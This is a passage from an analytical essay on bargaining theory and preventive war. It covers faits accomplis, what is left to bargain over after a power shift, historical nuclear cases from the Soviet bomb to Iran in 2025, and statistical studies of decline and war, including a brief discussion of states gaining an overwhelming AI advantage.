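
For example, suppose a challenger and a defender each have an even chance of winning a war over a territory worth 100, all of which the defender holds. War would cost each of them 10. If the challenger opens talks, the defender uses the time to build fortifications, which reduce the challenger's chance of winning to 30%. A settlement midway between the least each side would accept then gives the challenger 30. If the challenger instead seizes just under 60 by surprise, the defender is left with slightly more than the 40 it would expect from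 a war, so it accepts the loss. Even if the seizure costs 5, the challenger gets almost 55. The defender would be better off with an even split reached through talks, but it can't commit to not fortifying during them.

Here speed does help the challenger avoid a war, because the defender has no time to improve its position and then finds fighting no better than giving in. However, Tarar's model holds the balance of power constant, so it does not show what happens if the defender expects the challenger to grow stronger. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) combines faits accomplis with a changing balance of power. It extends Powell's model by letting the rising state seize territory with smaller losses than it would suffer in a war. The declining state then chooses whether to accept the seizure or fight.

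The option of a fait accompli makes preventive war more likely. The declining state already has to offer the rising state enough to make war unattractive. If the rising state can also take everything except what the declining state could expect from fighting, the offer has to be large enough to make taking it unattractive too.

In the earlier example, the declining state could keep as much as 28 of the later 90 if its rival's only alternative was war. If the rival can seize territory at a cost of 5, the declining state can keep only 13. A seizure would leave it with 8, and by conceding territory in advance it can also keep the 5 that the seizure would have cost its rival. This makes peace less attractive to the declining state from the start. When it makes the offers and its rival cannot seize anything, it keeps the peace as long as its chance of winning will not fall below 33%. When seizures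 are possible, the limit is 50%. A fall from 60% to 45% therefore causes a war only if seizures are possible.

Hastey also found that when power shifts faster from round to round, the rising state threatens larger seizures but waits until later in the shift to do so. Early on, it can gain a lot by waiting until it is stronger. Once most of the growth is over, it has less reason to wait and much more power to use. A fast-rising state's restraint is therefore weak evidence that it has modest aims.

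The declining state may also not know what losses its rival would suffer in seizing territory. It can learn something by making small concessions and watching whether the rival accepts them, but it may find out that its offers were too small only when the rival seizes territory. This method doesn't work if the shift is complete before the second offer.

### What a completed shift leaves to bargain over

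A seizure changes who would have to start a war. *Salami Tactics* (2021) explains that the state that has lost something knows that trying to reverse the loss would be worse for it than giving in, and that it would be responsible for any resulting war. This is one reason to expect peace after a very fast shift in power. The example can also be used to test a separate claim, that nothing is left to fight over.

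Fearon's bargaining range can exist after a shift in power as well as before it. The table shows the peaceful ways to divide the remaining 90 when each side would still lose 10 in a war.

| Weaker state's chance of winning | What a war is worth to it | Shares for the weaker state that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 | 44 to 64 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 to 28 |
| 11% | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 5% | −5.5 | 0 to 14.5 |

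Even when the weaker state has only a 5% chance of winning, both states prefer a range of peaceful outcomes to war, because the stronger state would rather leave the weaker state as much as 14.5 than fight. But the weaker state can no longer insist on any share. With a 20% chance of winning, it can refuse an offer of 5, because war is worth 8 to it. With a 5% chance, war is worth less than nothing to it, and if both sides know this, its threat to fight is not credible.

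Both situations can be peaceful, but in peace by settlement the weaker state keeps a share because it would fight for it, while in peace by submission it keeps whatever the stronger state decides to leave. The stronger state might still be generous if it wants trade or a cooperative population, but it has less reason to be if its advantage means it would lose little by fighting. If its losses from fighting fell from 10 to 1, the most it would give up to avoid war would fall from 14.5 to 5.5.

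A completed shift therefore moves the bargaining range without removing it. A very large shift also leaves the weaker state unable to demand a particular settlement within that range. The weaker state might still fight, for several reasons.

The weaker state might still fight after the shift because it doesn't believe its chance of winning has fallen. Suppose the shift was secret and that chance is now 20%, but the state still thinks it is 60%. It values a war over the remaining 90 at 44, so it rejects an offer of 18. It would accept only if it believed its chance was no higher than 31%. Merely announcing a new weapon won't convince it, because a bluffing state would make the same announcement. A demonstration could, but it might also show the weaker state how to defend itself. The secrecy that protected the shift from a preventive attack can thus cause a war once the shift is complete.

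The rising state can also provoke a war by taking too much. In Hastey's model, it seizes territory up to the exact point at which its rival would fight, so it must know what war would cost that rival. In the example, it would leave the weaker state 8 when that state's chance of winning is 20%. If war would actually cost the weaker state only 5, fighting is worth 13 to that state, so it fights rather than accept 8. The rising state could avoid this by leaving a margin for error, but it would give up territory it could have kept.

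A third reason is that more may be at stake than the original dispute. A state with a 5% chance of winning and a war cost of 10 would still fight rather than lose something worth more than 200 to it, because 5% of that exceeds 10. A government might value its own survival this highly. It might also count the cost of war as lower if it expected destruction either way. Nuclear retaliation complicates this further, since a state may be able to do terrible damage to an opponent it has no hope of defeating.

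*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term "trampling" for a state exploiting an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another state's survival. The paper focuses mainly on what a rival might do beforehand if it expected to be trampled.

The more completely a secret shift would remove the declining state's ability to resist, the less suspicion that state needs to justify an early attack. In the original example, the shift left the declining state with 24, and the threshold was 28%. If the shift would instead reduce its chance of winning to 5%, and it would then submit and let the rising state take the entire 90, it would keep only the 6 it had received earlier. The threshold falls to about 19%. If it would also lose something worth another 100, such as its independence, and a war today would not put that at risk, the threshold falls below 7%.

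The rising state could try to promise a settlement instead of submission, but the usual commitment problem gets worse as the advantage grows. Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. Penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a state that has become far richer and more powerful. Its intentions may also change, either because it has new leaders or because the old ones find that they enjoy dominance. They conclude that the rising state would find it difficult to make its restraint credible if its rival were certain that such an advantage was imminent.

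An uncertain rival needs less reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the other side is about to get one, or that the other side would use it to destroy the rival. Patell and Guest argue that modest reassurance could therefore be enough to keep it from attacking. In the original example, suppose the declining state thinks a secret shift is 40% likely, which is enough to make it attack. If it came to believe the stronger state had an even chance of still giving it the old share of 60, the probability of a harmful shift would fall to 20%, and it would do better to wait.

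## Historical cases of sudden power shifts

Governments have faced these choices most often over nuclear weapons. A first bomb can change the balance between two states much faster than economic growth can, and a rival rarely knows exactly when the bomb will be ready. The cases differ in how long the shift took, when the rival recognized it, and what the rival's leaders decided and did.

### The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb

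The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, after about three years of work, and dropped one on Hiroshima 21 days later. Stalin knew of the project through spies, but the Soviet Union was then an American ally and had no practical way to stop it. He responded by ordering a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The American breakthrough did not lead to war, but it did not make Stalin compliant either. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when the United States was still the only nuclear power.

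American leaders expected to lose their atomic monopoly, and some wanted to consider striking first. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised in December 1947 that the United States must be prepared to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the advice to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, so that President Truman would consider them carefully. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal noted that these paragraphs implied a new law, under which the president would have a duty to order an atomic strike to forestall one on the United States. The proposals blurred the line between preventive and preemptive war because they concerned stopping a surprise attack but did not specify how imminent it had to be.

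Preventive war never became official policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." There was also a military reason for caution, because the American atomic monopoly fell well short of an overwhelming advantage. Early postwar studies concluded that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. The Harmon Report of 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government.

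The CIA also misjudged how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the agency's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later.

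The analysts had evidence that should have worried them. In January 1947 the agency learned that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal from ore, so the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the country had too little ore. They also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had the help of spies and already knew that a bomb could work.

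Detecting the test took much less time. Burr (2009) recounts that an American weather plane collected radioactive particles between Japan and Alaska on 3 September, five days after the explosion. On 9 September the CIA's director reported "abnormal radio-active contamination" to Truman, who announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. The timing was lucky for the United States, because its monitoring network had begun operating routinely only by that spring.

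Truman responded to the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, with an arms build-up. He ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and in April his officials proposed a huge increase in military spending. Some of the most public calls for preventive war also came after the test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post as head of the Air War College.

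The Soviet test came as a surprise, but speed is a poor explanation for why the United States did not attack. American officials had expected a Soviet bomb since at least 1946 and could have struck at any time in the next three years. They also had time after the test, since Burr notes that the Soviet Union could still deliver very few atomic weapons at the end of 1951 and started large-scale production only in 1953. American officials may not have realized they had this time, because Air Force intelligence judged in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic weapons to the northwestern United States.

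The end of the American nuclear monopoly brought a different danger, this time from the rising state. According to Burr, the bomb emboldened Stalin to support his ally North Korea's invasion of the South, which began in June 1950. Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China, but the case counts against the idea that a completed shift in power leaves little to fight about.

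### China's test in 1964

China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, surprised few people in Washington. By January 1963, President Kennedy's national security adviser had told the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. The United States therefore had at least 21 months to act before the test.

According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing China's nuclear facilities and sending in covert paramilitary teams, and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan's leaders. One official, William Foster, raised the possibility of an "accidental drop". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) interprets this as a bombing that the United States might have arranged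 with Moscow. In July 1963, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy seriously intended a strike.

Meanwhile, State Department planners concluded that a Chinese bomb would change little. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study in which they advised that "present policies require no change". They expected China to go on supporting revolutions and fighting small border wars, much as it already did. They thought even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance between China and the United States. A National Security Archive collection includes an October 1963 judgement that a bomb's main military value to China would be to deter attacks on its territory.

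On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack China without provocation. China tested one 31 days later. Intelligence analysts had identified the test site in August and thought it could be ready within two months, though they did not expect a test before 1965.

In this case, the declining state saw the shift coming, had plans to stop it and had time to carry them out. It held back largely because it expected the shift to be small. China then needed two more years to test a missile with a nuclear warhead, and more than a decade after that to deploy missiles that could reach most of the United States. In the meantime, its nuclear program remained a possible target. In August 1969, after border clashes between China and the Soviet Union, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United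 States would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear facilities.

### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

Iraq's first attempt to obtain nuclear technology was slow and public. France agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor, Osirak, and Israel's government soon saw it as a source of plutonium for bombs. In April 1979 saboteurs, who most historians believe were Israeli, damaged parts for the reactor in a French warehouse. Israel's cabinet approved an air strike in October 1980, and eight bombers destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

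Israel bombed the reactor about five and a half years after the French deal, when Iraq was probably still years away from a bomb. But Israel faced a much earlier deadline, because the reactor was due to start up within months and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Although the shift in power was gradual, Israel's best option for stopping it was about to disappear suddenly.

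Iraq responded to the Israeli attack by starting a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its size only after the 1991 Gulf War, and dismantled it over the following years. Scholars still argue about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

Iraq was not close to building a nuclear bomb when the United States invaded in 2003, so there was no shift in power to prevent. UN inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, and American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of what happened there after that. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq could build a bomb within the decade, or within a year if it obtained weapons-grade material from abroad. President Bush argued that month that the United States could not wait for a "smoking gun" that might be a mushroom cloud.

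Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the UN Security Council that he had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. Debs and Monteiro attribute the invasion partly to American leaders' expectation that they would lose little by invading. But they had other motives too, including a wish to remove Saddam, so the case cannot show how much the fear of a sudden breakthrough contributed.

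### North Korea up to 2006

North Korea's route to a bomb was longer, and much of it was public. In May 1994 its technicians began unloading the Yongbyon reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb the site, but its commanders warned that a war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. In June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and negotiated a freeze on the nuclear program, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

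Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, points out that the agreement provided a verified obstacle to making plutonium for weapons at Yongbyon while it lasted. Meanwhile, North Korea pursued uranium enrichment, and the United States was slow to keep its commitments. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one on 9 October 2006.

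The United States thus had more than twelve years between its first serious plan to attack and North Korea's nuclear test, including almost four years after the inspectors left. Each North Korean step toward a bomb was a new warning. The United States did not attack because a war would have caused extremely heavy losses, and China's protection of North Korea added to the risk. North Korea could already inflict those losses without nuclear weapons, so it did not need to build a bomb quickly to deter an attack.

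### Iran and breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a clear case of governments trying to control how fast power might shift. American negotiators used a measure called breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing the limits on its enrichment. Before the agreement, they estimated that this would take two to three months, and they wanted it to take at least a year.

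Breakout time depends mainly on how many centrifuges are running and how much enriched uranium can be fed into them. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges for ten years. It would also keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67% for fifteen years, far below the roughly 90% enrichment that a weapon normally requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would monitor its facilities closely.

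The negotiators were in effect trying to ensure that the shift would take longer than their response. Suppose inspectors need a month to confirm a breakout and governments need another six months to decide and act. A twelve-month breakout then leaves five months to spare, so governments can wait for proof. With a two-month breakout, they would have to act on suspicion or risk being too late.

A country with enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb still has to build a working weapon, which might take several months or more than a year. But that uranium, in metal form, has a volume of about a litre and a half, and once Iran had moved it out of a known plant, an attacker might not know what to bomb. Negotiators therefore measured the time until they might lose track of Iran's material, rather than the longer time until it had a weapon.

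President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and had already done most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade.

The IAEA's board declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran was violating its obligations. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, and the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

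Israel's attack on Iran fits the prediction that a very short breakout time makes a government strike without waiting for proof. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. On the day of the attack, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have one within a year or even a few months. But by then Iran's breakout time had been a few weeks or less for at least two years. War had since become less dangerous for Israel, which had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah in the second half of 2024. The short breakout time gave Israel a reason to attack, and the reduced danger probably explains much of the timing.

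Iran's programme is now much harder to observe. Reuters reported that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access and warned that nobody had verified its stock of enriched uranium. On 7 December, PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) quoted Iran's nuclear chief as saying that the country's own experts could rebuild the damaged installations.

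Without inspections, outside governments cannot reliably calculate Iran's breakout time. The attack probably increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb through its known plants, but it also made it harder for Iran's rivals to tell whether it was using another route. If the models of secret arming are right, that uncertainty makes a further attack based only on suspicion more likely.

### How often states have hidden a nuclear programme successfully

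In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Narang classifies nuclear programmes by how states pursued them. Some large countries "sprint" openly because nobody can easily stop them. Other states build a bomb under the protection of a great power. Vulnerable states without such a protector have to hide their programmes.

Of the ten states that have tried to build a nuclear bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer's (2024) review, *Seeking The Bomb*. MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* counts 19 states that tried to develop nuclear weapons, of which 10 succeeded. The other nine successes were six sprinters, including the Soviet Union and China, and three states with protectors: Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. So every state that sprinted or had a protector got the bomb.

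Not all of the nine failures ended in an attack. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their programmes, and Libya agreed to abandon its own in December 2003. Syria came closer to success. Its engineers had been building a North Korean-designed reactor in the desert for several years before Israel obtained photographs of the interior in the spring of 2007. Israeli jets bombed it that September. Narang says that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, "came within weeks of the finish line", but the finish line here was starting the reactor, and producing a bomb would have taken much longer.

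South Africa built its nuclear weapons in the 1980s and revealed them in 1993, after dismantling them. Its programme was only partly secret, because a Soviet satellite had spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977 and American officials suspected that South Africa was working on a bomb. Narang thinks the officials could not see the programme clearly because the country was so far south and was good at concealing how much uranium it could enrich.

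One success in ten does not establish a reliable rate. If the ten attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The count also omits any programmes that nobody has discovered. It includes South Africa only because the government chose to reveal its programme.

The figure is also weak evidence that a rival would discover a fast secret programme, since the programmes it covers generally lasted for years. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of discovering a secret programme in any given year. A ten-year programme would then stay hidden about 11% of the time, roughly as often as in Narang's cases, but a six-month programme would stay hidden 89% of the time. A rushed programme might be more conspicuous, which would reduce the difference.

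### Two contrasting cases

Germany could easily see Russia's military growth before the First World War. Russia's parliament debated a programme to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German frontier faster. German war plans relied on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilize, so these railways threatened the plans directly.

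Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued for war "the sooner the better" at a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign minister that Russia would be too strong in two or three years. On 5 July 1914, a week after the assassination in Sarajevo, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia. If the preventive motive mattered as much as Fearon thinks, the shift in power toward Russia was dangerous because it was large, visible and slow enough for Germany to act before it was complete.

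The Soviet collapse was at least as large and somewhat faster, taking about 25 months. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, Germany reunified on 3 October 1990, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union ceased to exist on 26 December 1991. Few governments had expected the collapse, though it happened in public view.

The Soviet Union had plenty of time to fight. It still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany when the Berlin Wall opened, and around 30,000 nuclear weapons. But a war against the West would not have repaired its economy or kept its republics from leaving. Its leaders also had little reason to fear an invasion once they were weaker, because they had a second-strike force, which is a nuclear force that can survive a first attack and be used to retaliate. West Germany made the decline easier to accept by agreeing to pay about 12 billion marks towards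 the withdrawal of Soviet troops, which resembles the compensation Fearon describes in older diplomacy.

The nearest thing to a preventive attack was a coup attempt inside the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on 20 August 1991 that would have transferred much of the central government's power to the republics. Hardliners launched the coup on 19 August to stop him. They had tolerated almost two years of losses, but acted the day before a change they thought would be irreversible. The coup failed within three days and sped up the Soviet collapse.

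### Did speed prevent war?

The table compares how long each declining state had to act. "Speed" refers to the claim that a shift can finish before a rival responds, and "fear" refers to the claim that the prospect of a sudden shift leads rivals to attack earlier.

| Case | Time available to the declining state | Response | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb, 1945 | Several years of reports from spies | Built its own bomb | Neither |
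| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Almost 3 years after the first CIA estimate | Arms build-up | Neither |
| China, 1964 | At least 21 months | Accepted the test | Neither |
| Iraq, 1981 | About 5½ years after the reactor deal | Air strike | Fear |
| Iraq, 2003 | No shift was under way | Invasion | Fear |
| North Korea, 2006 | Over 12 years after the first strike plan | Negotiations and sanctions | Neither |
| South Africa, 1980s | Years of suspicion, but little firm evidence | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions | Partly speed |
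| Syria, 2007 | About 6 months after the key evidence | Air strike | Partly fear |
| Iran, 2025 | Over 20 years after the exposure of its enrichment work | Bombing campaign | Fear |
| Germany, 1914 | More than 2 years left | War | Partly fear |
| Soviet collapse, 1989–91 | About 25 months | Negotiated withdrawal | Neither |

No case clearly shows a shift that avoided war because it was too fast. South Africa comes closest, but it escaped notice through many years of secrecy, and probably no great power would have attacked it anyway. A better explanation for the peaceful cases is that war looked too damaging, the shift looked small, or fighting would not have stopped it.

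The cases in which fear of a power shift led to an attack are stronger evidence, but also imperfect. Israel in 1981 and 2025 and the United States in 2003 all attacked before their targets had a bomb, partly because their leaders thought that if they waited for certainty, they might act too late. Israel's strike on Syria is a clearer example of a state detecting a nuclear programme and stopping it in time. Germany feared a change that would take years, so its decision supports the ordinary theory of preventive war more than the idea that speed adds a special danger.

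The attacks also show roughly how long states take to respond. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor a little over seven months after the Israeli cabinet approved the strike, and Syria's about six months after obtaining the photographs. Netanyahu has said he ordered preparations for the attack on Iran in November 2024, about seven months before it began. These intervals are close to the six months assumed in the earlier calculations, but Israel might have moved faster if it had needed to. Germany could go to war 27 days after promising to support Austria-Hungary because its army had prepared plans and mobilization timetables years before.

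There are too few cases to separate the effect of speed from the effects of other differences between them. The cases are also not independent, because Israel carried out or began three of the attacks, and its governments have openly said since 1981 that they will not let hostile neighbours build nuclear weapons. Those attacks may reflect one country's policy more than a general tendency.

Selection could bias the record in both directions. Historians study nuclear weapons programmes that became known, so they may miss some that were completed or ended unnoticed. They also miss programmes that states never started for fear of an attack. Shaw makes a related criticism of Narang, whose cases include only states that seriously explored nuclear weapons.

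The most serious limitation is that almost all of these shifts took years. The Cuban missile crisis is a rare example of one that took weeks. The first Soviet medium-range missiles reached Cuba in September 1962, and an American spy plane photographed their launch sites on 14 October. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October, while his commanders prepared air strikes and an invasion. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, after Kennedy had privately promised to remove American ones from Turkey. By then the CIA believed all 24 medium-range launchers were operational. The Soviet Union had nearly finished installing these missiles before the United States noticed, yet Kennedy was still willing to risk war to have them removed.

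## Statistical studies of speed and of unequal power

To study more than a dozen historical cases, political scientists have built datasets that cover many pairs of states over a century or two, and looked for the conditions under which wars began. But these datasets reduce power to a few yearly figures and contain very few fast shifts.

### How rare rapid shifts are

Many of these studies measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world total on six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population.

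Debs and Monteiro searched the index for rapid shifts between major powers at peace from 1816 to 2007. They found only three shifts of more than 10% in a single year on the full index, but 111 on the military components alone. The gap supports their view that fast shifts come from decisions to arm, since economies and populations rarely change that quickly. Their later paper *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) again describes large, rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare.

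Three cases are far too few to show how dangerous such shifts are. Even three peaceful outcomes would not have ruled out a 63% risk of war after each shift at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting only peacetime shifts may also exclude the most dangerous ones, because one that provoked a war within months could drop out of the sample.

The 111 military shifts are more numerous but harder to interpret. The index counts money and soldiers, so a country's score changes sharply when it drafts a million men, but also when it sends a million home after a war, which doesn't threaten other countries. A new weapon may barely change the score. For example, the project that built the first atomic bombs cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War.

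The figures are also yearly, so a shift that takes two months and one that takes twelve can produce the same entry. They therefore cannot distinguish shifts below the eleven-month limit calculated earlier from those just above it, which is where evidence matters most to the argument for extreme speed.

### Whether declining states fight

The theory of preventive war depends on what leaders expect, which is harder to measure than what later happened. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. In pairs of states, as one state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

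This is good evidence for the ordinary theory because it links attacks to growth that leaders could have predicted, not to growth that historians noticed afterwards. But it concerns the size of the shift leaders expected, not how long it would take. Such forecasts can also include only growth that is predictable from earlier figures. The result therefore supports the claim that foreseeing a shift is dangerous, but it does not test whether unforeseen shifts are safe.

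Levy had proposed that the preventive motive grows with the expected rate of military decline. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, found something close to the opposite for economic decline. They studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of countries by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. The faster a state fell, the more it retrenched, cutting its military spending and foreign commitments and relying more on allies.

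Their Belfer Center policy summary, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that between 11 and 15 of the 18 declining powers retrenched, depending on how strictly retrenchment is defined. War broke out close to the change in rank in only one to four cases, or 6% to 22%. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Over five years, they increased military spending by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for powers that were not declining. Those in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, about twice the usual number.

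A fast-declining state therefore does not always attack. But economic decline differs from the shifts in the bargaining models. The state that overtakes the declining one need not be an enemy, and attacking it might do nothing to revive the declining economy. Britain, for example, had little to gain from a war with the United States over which country produced more. By contrast, an attack might stop a rival that is about to acquire a new weapon from getting it.

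The cases are also less varied than their number suggests. MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, cut the list to 16, and Britain is the declining power in six of them, according to a review by Defense One (2018). Cases of steep decline matter most for a question about speed, but a review from IISS (2020), a strategic studies institute at Peking University, points out that two of them, Russia in 1903 and France in 1925, fit the theory worst.

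Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects to measuring decline by economic output, because governments act on what they believe about their position. Output data don't reflect Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. They also don't reflect the American debate about preventive war between 1949 and 1954, because the United States never appears in the data as a declining power. Zelikow would instead have listed the periods when each government argued about its own decline. He expects that such a list might be three times as long and would still contain many successful retrenchments.

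But his Chinese examples suggest more varied responses. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it sought better relations with the United States. Both times China was weakening relative to a main rival, but only the second response looks like retrenchment.

### Why the declining state's war plan might matter

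Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, found war to be much more common. He examined twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the weaker state's economy changed by at least 20% relative to the stronger one's over roughly a decade. War broke out in ten of them.

Lee looked to war plans to explain why some declining states attack and others do not. A maneuver strategy aims to get behind the enemy's main forces and cut them off from their commanders and supplies, as Germany did to France in 1940. An attrition strategy wears the enemy down in a series of direct battles. Lee predicted that declining states would start wars if they had a maneuver strategy, and that the shift in power would pass peacefully if they had only an attrition strategy.

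| Declining state's strategy | Cases | Declining state started a war | Rising state started a war | No war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maneuver | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Only the first prediction was well supported. Attrition strategies did not bring peace, because in four cases the rising state attacked. Bargaining theory does not easily explain those four attacks, since a state that is getting stronger should prefer to wait. But the declining state attacked in all five cases with a maneuver strategy, and in only one of the seven without.

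Lee gives three reasons for this. A maneuver strategy offers a chance of a quick victory with few losses. It depends on surprise, so the declining state cannot reveal its real strength, and the rising state offers too little to satisfy the declining one. The strategy may also soon stop working, because the rising state can use its extra troops to close the gaps the strategy would exploit.

The last reason complicates any measure of speed. Russia's army grew over many years, but Germany's war plan would have failed once Russian mobilization became fast enough. A slow change in resources can suddenly take away a military option. The declining state then has a deadline, as Israel had before Iraq's reactor started up, even if yearly figures do not change sharply.

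Lee's sample is weaker than it looks. The ten wars come from only six outbreaks of fighting, and four of the ten began in the summer of 1914. In every case that led to war, the period he selected ends in the year the fighting began, although he presents the selection as independent of whether war occurred. The periods last from 8 to 54 years, so none resembles a shift completed in months.

Lee found war in 83% of cases and MacDonald and Parent in at most 22% because they chose cases and counted wars differently. Lee included only pairs in which the declining state's military planners regarded the rising state as their main enemy in the region. He stopped at 1945 and counted a war at any time in a long period. MacDonald and Parent included declines with no particular enemy, continued into the nuclear age and looked for wars near the change in rank. The studies also differ on which states were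 declining. In Lee's data, Russia was rising relative to Japan until their war in 1904, while MacDonald and Parent place a major Russian decline in 1903.

The most natural reading of the two studies is that decline alone seldom leads to war, but decline relative to a feared enemy often does, particularly if the declining state thinks it can win quickly. Neither study shows that a faster shift makes war more likely, and neither includes a shift so fast that the declining state had no time to decide whether to fight.

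### Seizures of territory

Political scientists have counted some changes that states complete within days, but these involve land, not the balance of power. Dan Altman's 2017 study, quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, found 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state seized territory by fait accompli, and only 13 when a state gained territory through a public threat.

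The figures show how states gained territory, but they leave out attempts that gained nothing, so they don't give a success rate for either method. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to a summary by the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, while today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war. But miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945.

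Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 was too fast for Britain to prevent, but it still led to war because Britain could take the islands back. Argentina landed troops on 2 April and controlled the capital the same day. Britain's first warships left for the islands three days later, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June.

A seizure of land usually leaves the loser nearly as strong as before. A completed shift in power weakens the loser's ability to reverse it, so it might provoke fewer wars than land seizures do. On the other hand, states that seize land can reduce the risk of war by choosing places of little value, while a state that gains a huge military advantage cannot similarly make it look small to its rivals.

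### Peace between unequal states

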